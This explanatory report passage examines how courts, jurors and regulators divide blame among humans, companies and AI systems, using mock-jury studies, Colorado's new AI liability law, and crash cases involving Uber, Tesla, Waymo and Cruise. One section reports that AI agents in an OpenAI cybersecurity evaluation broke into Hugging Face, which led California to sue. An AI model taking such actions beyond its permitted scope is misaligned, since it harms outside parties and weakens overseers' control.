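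Few mock jurors invented a little fault to get the victim paid, which is another worry when one of the parties is a rich company. In the third phase, fault shares crossed a legal threshold in 10 of 258 records after the juror learned about a rule that made the threshold matter, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which was enough for the victim to receive something, and repeated almost the same explanation as before. But the researchers did not tell jurors who could afford to pay, which removed much of the temptation. Real jurors can often guess that a software company has more money than the person who typed the prompt.

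A more direct remedy would be to let jurors assign the AI a share of fault and have the court add it to the company's. Courts already treat employers this way. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer liable for 64%. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this analogy but do not commit to it. This remedy would keep the victim from bearing the AI's share, but a company might then pay for the errors of an AI it had tested and deployed with care.

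### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado lawmakers chose to divide fault between companies. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, lending, housing and health care.

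When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court determines how much of the fault lies with the system's developer and how much with the company that deployed it. The developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* explains. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* adds that the law creates no new joint and several liability. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's own discrimination.

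Suppose a bank uses a program bought from a developer, the program rejects applicants because of their race, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the bank and 40% on the developer. Unless an existing rule makes the bank liable for the whole loss, an applicant could lose 40% of the compensation if the developer went bankrupt. Little of the AI's share of the fault is likely to shift to the applicant, however, because people rarely contribute to their own rejection for a loan. The rule would not help the family of the man with chest pain unless the triage AI had ranked him low for a discriminatory reason.

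### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

In many malpractice trials, jurors decide whether a doctor met the duty of care, without dividing fault between the doctor and a machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect that decision. In one of the study's two cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a patient's brain, and the patient sues. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan and what it had found.

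| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The correct warning probably explains part of the result in the last row, as it may have in the chemotherapy study. Bernstein suspects that people also tend to think AI gets everything right, and reports that telling jurors about its error rates made them more sympathetic to radiologists who disagreed with it.

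Jurors in these cases see only a warning that turned out to be correct. If nine of every ten of an AI's warnings are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right, but the patients who sue will be those whose warnings were correct. Jurors cannot judge whether the dismissal was careless unless they know how often the AI's warnings are wrong.

The second and third rows describe dual-error cases. The machine's failure did not make jurors harsher on the radiologist. The share who sided with the patient was about six percentage points lower than when there was no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The share fell much further when jurors learned that such mistakes happen at a known rate. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assigned bank employees more responsibility for an error when their teammate was an AI, but nobody in those stories knew who had made the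 error, whereas here everyone knew that the radiologist had missed the bleed.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up that the team published in March 2026, reports results from 282 mock jurors. In this study, the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI and then with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did, which is close to the earlier study's figure for a radiologist without any AI.

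The experiment cannot show whether jurors were impressed by the second look or by the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, also notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem too. The patient in the experiment suffered the same brain damage whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect its doctors in court without knowing whether it catches more bleeds.

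Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries about the opposite response. According to Penn State, he thinks the risk of being sued discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to more follow-up scans, anxiety and expense for healthy patients.

Public opinion matters less directly where ordinary people do not decide these cases. In Germany, courts appoint independent medical experts, whose views often settle whether a doctor was careless. This is why Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed German doctors as well as the public in their chemotherapy study. The doctors were also more lenient towards a colleague who agreed with the AI, so replacing jurors with experts may not remove the pressure on doctors to agree with it.

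### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

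- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It tracked her until the end but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- About 1 second before impact, the operator looked up from the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, she began to steer left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

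The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil lawsuits for damages.

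They do help to show how much control the operator had. At 45 mph, the car covered about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She therefore had a better chance of avoiding it than a driver who gets a warning two seconds before impact. But the investigators considered her long distraction typical of people who supervise automation. Uber could have expected such lapses, and the NTSB found that the company had not done enough to prevent them.

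Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. That November they had still not decided whether to charge the operator (Insurance Journal, 2019). In 2020 a grand jury charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

This looks like a moral crumple zone, since the person in the driver's seat was the only one to face a criminal charge, although she deserved at least some of the blame. It is harder to say whether Uber deserved a charge too. Criminal negligence is easier to prove against someone filmed looking away than against a company whose failure consisted of many decisions by different people.

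Uber still faced some consequences. Arizona suspended its permission to test, and Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. It then withdrew its self-driving cars from the state, eliminating about 300 jobs, including those of other backup drivers, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to show how they would manage inattentive operators, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*.

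### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Tesla case, the driver also bore most of the fault, but the company owed very large damages. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

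McGee settled with the victims before the trial, so Tesla was the only defendant. The company argued that McGee alone was to blame. The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the car could drive itself. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

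In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The payment has two parts, which follow different rules.

| | Full loss | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| **Total** | | **$242.6 million** |

Compensatory damages cover the victims' losses, and Tesla owes only its 33% share of them. The full losses in the table are calculated from that share. McGee's share was the remaining amount, about $86.5 million, and Tesla does not have to pay whatever his settlement left unpaid. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have tried to collect that from Tesla.

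Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant's own conduct and discourage others from repeating it, so the jury did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault. They make up 82% of what Tesla owes. The jurors may therefore have thought that McGee was mainly responsible for the crash and that Tesla had behaved badly enough to deserve a heavy penalty.

Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer, according to Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*. Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal reported. In July, Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive penalties discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had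 failed to apply a cap in Florida law, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), in *Three State Attorneys General Ask for Tesla Verdict to Be Overturned*. Limiting punitive damages to three times the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

The outcome also depended on who got hurt. According to Marquette University Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. If McGee had been the victim and his family had sued, the same 67% share of the fault would have left them with no compensation from Tesla in most states.

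### Cases that never reach a verdict

Benavides is unusual because Tesla settles most lawsuits of this kind or gets them dismissed. It won two trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). After the Florida verdict, it settled several more cases, including one over a teenager's death in California in 2019.

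The settlements continued in 2026. In one case, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. His family claimed that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do. The judge allowed that claim to proceed and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Tesla settled on confidential terms before trial.

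Electrek takes the settlements as a sign that Tesla fears juries. That is plausible after a $243 million verdict, but companies also settle to save legal costs and avoid publicity. Either way, the cases that reach a verdict are a poor sample of all the cases. If Tesla settles the ones where its technology looks worst, the remaining verdicts will make juries seem more inclined to blame drivers than they are.

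### Reading verdicts against the three views

Neither case can show whether people blame a machine more than a person for the same error. The 33% in Benavides was Tesla's share of the fault, not Autopilot's, and it reflected decisions by people at the company, such as where to let drivers use the system. There was also no trial over an identical crash in an ordinary car to compare it with.

The two cases fit the view that the human working with the machine takes most of the blame, and the 67% resembles what Awad and colleagues found when both drivers of a shared car made mistakes. But the Uber operator and McGee had both taken their eyes off the road because of a phone, which breaks one of the best-known rules of driving. Someone who thinks blame goes to whoever broke a rule would also expect them to get a large share. Telling the two views apart would require a jury verdict on an overseer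 whose lapse was minor compared with the machine's error.

The legal questions also differed. Prosecutors in Arizona had to decide whether they could prove a crime, while jurors in Florida had to decide how to divide responsibility and whether to punish a company. Even if the public had felt the same about both crashes, the legal results could have differed as much as they did.

Mock-jury studies avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one fact and keep the rest the same. The radiology experiments are good evidence that jurors are harsher on a doctor who ignores an AI's correct warning, which fits the rule-based view. However, they did not measure how much jurors blamed the AI when it missed the bleed. Nguyen and colleagues did ask about the AI, but their jurors decided alone, online, about invented people, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony and have to persuade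 one another.

One recent lawsuit might have been a better test than either Tempe or Benavides. In 2023 Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla using the Full Self-Driving system hit and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator has since identified other crashes in poor visibility in which the system failed to warn the driver in time to react. Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver, so a jury could have had to decide how much to blame a person supervising a machine that could not see. The case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

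## What regulators do after an incident

Without waiting for a lawsuit, regulators can respond to a crash by taking vehicles off the road, pressing a company to fix them or writing new rules. If they follow public blame, they could be too strict or too lenient.

### Overreaction and underreaction

Liu and Du found that people blame automation more than a driver when only one of them caused the crash. The overreaction prediction is that voters who feel this way may demand tougher rules for machines than the danger justifies, and that regulators may give in.

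Awad and colleagues expect the public to underreact to crashes in which a human shared the fault, because their participants blamed the human more than the car in such cases. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that top-down regulation might be needed to correct this "public under-reaction to crashes in shared control cases." Regulators could press carmakers to improve their cars where lenient juries do not, but they may not if they also blame the driver or hear few complaints.

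Both predictions can be true, because a car with driver assistance has a driver to share the fault, unlike a robotaxi. Regulators would then be strict with unsupervised cars and lenient with supervised ones, even if the supervised cars did more harm. American regulators have behaved roughly like this in recent years, though it is harder to tell whether blame is the reason.

### The Waymo freeway ban

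Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By April its cars were driving into roadworks. The dates below up to June come from Waymo's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November dates come from *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

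| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo's safety committee reviews these events and restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
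| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police cars that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state |
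| 17 November | The ban becomes public |

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the recall was a software update and Waymo's second recall in just over a month. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The new software was meant to correct both faults and slow the cars when they might be in a construction zone. Passengers seem to have returned to freeways later than the cars did, since Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return at the end of July.

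*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, who explained the ban by calling the driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Popa quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which Groveman added that the incursions had continued despite "a prior restriction" and corrective actions after the incidents of 18 May. He did not say who had imposed that restriction. It may not have been a state order, since Waymo's filing attributes the May stop to the company's own committee.

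Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called them "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority.

Despite the phrase "imminent hazard," the ban covers only driverless trips on freeways. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and it still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV restricted Waymo's driverless permits for testing and for carrying the public, but suspended neither. Under rules the state adopted in April, the department can now limit where a company's cars drive, how fast they go, how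 many it operates and in what weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

### Waymo's safety record

The ban appears to be an overreaction. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If these figures are right, human drivers covering the same miles would have had five to six times as many injury-causing crashes and about 20 times as many of the serious ones.

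However, the figures include only crashes, so they leave out cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anybody. They also run only to the end of June and combine different kinds of road. Waymo had carried the public on freeways for about six months when it stopped in May. Cars with a good average record can still have a serious weakness in one unusual situation, and the DMV banned them only from the roads where that weakness had appeared.

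The lack of collisions is less reassuring than it sounds. Waymo and the DMV have described 16 entries into freeway construction zones, 13 in the spring and three in November. Suppose that none of them ended in a collision, although Waymo has said this only of the entries on US 101. If each entry had a 17% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of 16 in a row without one would be:

(1 − 0.17)^16 ≈ 0.05

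The record cannot rule out a risk of about one in six per entry by the usual statistical standard. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because several cars entered the same closures, so their outcomes were not independent. A car travelling at freeway speed could also hit several workers at once.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. The record could therefore make the current system look better or worse than it is.

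The ban could still lead to more deaths and injuries, because some passengers will take a human-driven taxi on the freeway instead, and Waymo's cars may be safer there despite the roadworks. Settling this would require crash rates for freeways alone. But Waymo had tried to fix the problem twice in seven months and its cars had kept driving into work zones, so a ban limited to freeways looks like a defensible precaution rather than clear evidence of public hysteria.

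### Cruise and the missing footage

California took much broader action against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a crash that a human driver had started. On 2 October 2023, an unknown driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, who fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

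In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) says that the Cruise robotaxi's attempt to pull over after the first collision increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The DMV does not blame the robotaxi for that collision, but it treats the attempt to pull over as a sign that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a person is hurt.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists grounds that include the company's misrepresentation of safety information as well as unsafe vehicles. Cruise had met officials the day after the crash and shown them video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned this from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on 13 October.

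This makes Cruise a poor test of the overreaction prediction. A regulator has to rely on companies for most of what it knows about their cars. If a company leaves out the worst part of a crash, the regulator has reason to doubt its other crash reports too, and suspending its permits makes sense even if its cars are fairly safe. Nobody can tell from the order whether the DMV would have gone as far if Cruise had shown the whole video on the first day.

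Before the crash, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its robotaxis collided with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs. KQED reported that public opposition to driverless cars was growing in San Francisco at the time. The opposition may have influenced the decision, but the DMV had enough reasons without it.

### The Tesla recall

Federal regulators took far longer with Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autopilot. Like Waymo's recall, it was a software update.

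The update was meant mainly to change the driver's behavior. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which Tesla wrote, lists more prominent visual alerts, extra checks when drivers use the steering feature away from highways, and eventual loss of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Tesla described the defect as controls that might not be enough "to prevent driver misuse", and said it disagreed with the agency's analysis.

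NHTSA put more of the blame on the design. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because the data were too thin or another vehicle was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
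- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering feature by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

The 211 frontal crashes resemble the missed interventions for which participants in Awad and colleagues' study blamed the human more. NHTSA's investigators nonetheless treated inattention as something Tesla should have planned for, rather than as a reason to leave the company alone. The NTSB had treated the operator's distraction in the Tempe crash in much the same way.

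The remedy fell short of the problem NHTSA had identified. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same kinds in cars that already had the update, none with a recorded injury. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

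A separate investigation concerns how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which also needs a supervising driver, performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either missed the conditions impairing its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. A driver who relied on the alert would have had almost no effective control. The investigation began in October 2024 and now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

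The day after the Waymo ban became public, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which federal records listed Tesla's Autopilot or FSD as switched on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). The records do not establish that either system caused the crashes.

### Whether blame explains the difference

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Tesla Autopilot, 2021–2023 |
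|---|---|---|---|
| Was a human supervising? | No | No | Yes |
| Known harm | One pedestrian injured | None on US 101, according to Waymo | At least 13 fatal crashes |
| Time until action | 22 days after the crash | 6 days after the US 101 incident | 28 months after the investigation opened |
| Action | Suspension of driverless permits | Ban from freeways | Software update with more driver alerts |

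Regulators responded most mildly and slowly to the system involved in the most deaths, as the two predictions together would lead us to expect. But total deaths are a poor measure of danger here. Tesla had two million cars with Autopilot on the road and Waymo has a few thousand, so Tesla's total would be higher even if both systems were equally safe per mile.

Much of the difference in speed comes from the law. A robotaxi company needs California's permission to operate, and the DMV can withdraw that permission at once if it sees an unreasonable risk. The company then has to show that it has fixed the problem. A carmaker doesn't need NHTSA's permission to sell driver assistance. The agency has to investigate cars that people already own and build a case that they are defective, and the manufacturer can dispute every step.

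We can partly check this explanation by comparing how the same regulator treated different companies. NHTSA has the same recall powers over Waymo and Tesla, yet the driverless cars got the faster response. Waymo decided on its construction-zone recall three weeks after the incidents of 18 May, while Tesla took 28 months. But Waymo made this decision itself, and it had good reason to hurry because California could take away its permits. It also owned every affected car, so it did not have to persuade two million customers to accept a less convenient product.

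California's treatment of Tesla fits the underreaction prediction better. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla dropped the word from its marketing in the state and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

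Here the DMV did have a licence it could suspend, but it chose a lighter penalty. But the case was about advertising, and Tesla could correct an advertisement much more easily than Waymo could train its cars to recognise roadworks. The department might have been just as lenient with a robotaxi company over a misleading slogan.

Repeated failure explains the Waymo ban better than it explains why regulators treated Tesla differently. By November, Waymo knew about the problem and had told regulators it had a remedy, so a harsher response was reasonable. But Tesla's crashes also continued after its remedy, and NHTSA responded by opening another investigation.

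Concealment helps explain only the Cruise case. Tesla's safety reports may leave out some of the worst crashes for a different reason. A letter from Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communication system. A regulator that relied on those reports could underreact even if it didn't blame the driver.

Blame may also have had an effect earlier, when lawmakers and officials decided which cars would need a permit. Explaining the difference by permit powers therefore also requires explaining why those powers differ. California's permits cover cars designed to drive themselves and leave out driver assistance, on the assumption that the person behind the wheel is in charge. Both bans rested on a similar assumption, since Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver and Waymo kept its freeway tests with specialists.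 A trained specialist is probably a better overseer than a commuter, but the Tempe crash happened with a paid operator in the driver's seat. If officials overestimate how well people supervise machines, as participants seem to do when they blame a distracted driver, they will write rules that are too lenient on supervised systems.

No study links public blame to an actual rule, recall or permit decision. Nobody surveyed Californians about whom they blamed before the DMV acted against Waymo, and the regulators' documents do not mention public opinion. A video of the Waymo car trying to pass the police had spread widely by the time the ban became public, so officials may have felt some pressure. But the ban had been in force for six days before a newspaper reported it, and the DMV would probably have announced it if it had mainly wanted to calm an angry public.

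On this evidence, Waymo's failed fixes and differences in legal powers explain most of the contrast, though blame may also have contributed. The cases support the underreaction prediction more than the overreaction prediction, because NHTSA found a serious design fault in Autopilot and then doubted whether the recall had fixed it. But the agency's limited powers or Tesla's resistance could explain a weak remedy just as well as public blame of the driver could.

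### California's suit against OpenAI

Outside transport, regulators often have no permit to suspend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, the day before the state's ban on Waymo became public. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state called the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

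The state therefore blamed the developer, partly because it could not sue the agents. But the word "foreseeable" also matters, and NHTSA used it too when it described how drivers misused Autopilot. Both regulators focused on a point before things went wrong, when the company could have designed the system or the test differently. People are more likely to blame the company if they ask what was foreseeable than if they ask only who was in control at the time, which tends to lead them to blame a driver or a machine.

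The suit is hard to count as evidence for either prediction. OpenAI can contest its allegations, and a court may take years to decide them. A break-in by software agents is also very different from the car crashes that both predictions are based on. If California had a permit system for AI developers like the one it has for robotaxis, it could have restricted OpenAI's tests within days, as it did Waymo's freeway driving. Whether that would have been an overreaction depends on how likely another break-in was, and the state and the company would have had to argue about that likelihood.

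### Demands for safety and support for rules

People may want strict rules for machines without blaming them for anything. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found that people want self-driving cars to be far safer than the average human driver before they will use them. One reason was algorithm aversion, and another was that most people think they drive better than average.

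Suppose a driver believes she crashes half as often as the average person, and a company offers her a self-driving car that crashes 30% less often than average. For every 100 crashes that average drivers have, she expects 50 if she drives and 70 if the car does. She therefore thinks the car is 40% more dangerous than her own driving, although it would make most people safer. She may then want regulators to keep it off the road, even if she has never read about a crash.

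Reimer told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" if companies want to expand. By Waymo's own figures, its cars may already come close to this for serious crashes, yet they still drove into roadworks. Regulators therefore need more than a single figure for overall safety to decide whether to allow a car on a particular kind of road.

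Rahwan and Shariff also worked on the experiments with two drivers, so they have found reasons to expect both excessive demands on driverless cars and too little concern about supervised ones. However, what people require before they get into a car can differ from what they want the law to require of everyone. A nervous passenger can refuse to ride in a robotaxi and still think other adults should be free to ride in one.

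An experiment could test both predictions by asking people directly about rules. Some participants would read about a fatal error by a machine working alone, others about the same error with an overseer who failed to catch it, and others about a human working alone. All participants would then say how much they blamed each party and vote on specific measures, such as suspending the company's permit. If both predictions are right, support for a suspension should be highest when the machine was alone and lower when an overseer shared the fault. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison.

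Such an experiment should also offer rules aimed at the overseer. People who blame a distracted driver may want strict regulation of drivers, such as heavy fines for anyone who looks at a phone while the car drives itself, but no change to the car.

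## How blame affects the level of autonomy institutions choose

A hospital that buys a triage AI has to decide whether a nurse should approve its rankings. It will consider its patients, but probably also how blame for an error could harm the hospital itself, through lawsuits, lost permits or a damaged reputation. If the blame would be much worse when nobody was supervising the AI, the hospital may require the nurse's approval even when patients would be safer without it.

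### A model of the choice

Suppose an institution picks the option with the lowest cost:

cost = errors × (h + b)

Here h is the part of the harm from each error that the institution bears, for example by giving free treatment to a patient it has injured, and b is the loss it suffers from blame for each error. Both are measured in units of the total harm from one error, so h = 0.5 means the institution bears half of the harm and other people bear the rest. The figures below are invented.

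| Option | Errors | h | b | Cost to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| AI with a human who approves | 60 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 48 |
| AI alone | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 |

An institution takes the least blame when a human approves the AI's decisions, because that person takes some of it. It takes the most when the AI acts alone, because people can then blame only the AI and the institution that allowed this.

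The institution keeps the human, although AI alone would make 20 fewer errors. It would switch to AI alone only if the blame cost per error, b, fell below 0.7, making 40 × (0.5 + b) less than 48. If b stayed at 2, the institution would switch only if AI alone made 19 errors or fewer, less than a third as many as it makes with the human.

Blame distorts the choice here only because it differs between the options. If b were the same for all three, AI alone would cost the least, however large b was. Making the institution bear more of the harm would not help much. Even if it bore all of it (h = 1), the AI with an approving human would still cost less than AI alone (78 versus 120).

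In this example the nurse makes things worse, perhaps by overruling correct rankings. If she instead caught many of the AI's mistakes and brought the errors down to 30, the cost would fall to 24, and keeping her would also be the safest choice. An outsider who sees only that the hospital kept her can't tell whether she reduces errors or adds to them. The hospital may not know either, and it has little reason to pay for a study, since it would keep her whatever the study found.

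The model leaves out wages, speed and income, which may matter more than blame. Its average blame cost, b, also doesn't show how unevenly blame falls. If b is 2 over 40 errors, 39 of them could have no blame cost and one could have a blame cost of 80. A small company that could not survive that one error might avoid relying on AI alone even when the average looks acceptable.

### Escaping punishment by delegating

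The blame cost of 2 is based on the assumption that people judge an institution harshly for letting a machine act alone. California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips gives this some support. But a laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) suggests that delegating to a machine can reduce punishment.

The 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count towards another participant's pay. The agent was another person for some participants and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to perform about as well as the people in the room. The computer picked one answer at random, and the other participant earned extra money if it was correct.

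That participant could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. Participants set the amounts in advance for each possible case. The table shows the averages, converted into euros.

| Result | Human group: own work | Human group: delegated | Machine group: own work | Machine group: delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +2.03 | +2.09 | +2.38 | +2.70 |
| Wrong answer | +0.73 | +0.83 | +0.85 | +1.30 |

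After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm got €0.44 more than people who had relied on their own work (*p* = 0.041). Delegating to a human made no statistically significant difference. The average payments were all positive, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward after a wrong answer.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the two separate tests. Feier and colleagues did not report testing whether delegating to a machine gave a larger advantage (€0.44) than delegating to a human (€0.10). A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in five. Participants also gave €0.32 more to people whose algorithm had succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants may have approved of using the algorithm rather than excused its failures.

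Participants did not seem to exploit the effect. 56% delegated when the agent was an algorithm and 46% when it was a human, a difference that could again be due to chance. Participants were more likely to delegate when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which was a sensible way to help the person whose pay was at stake.

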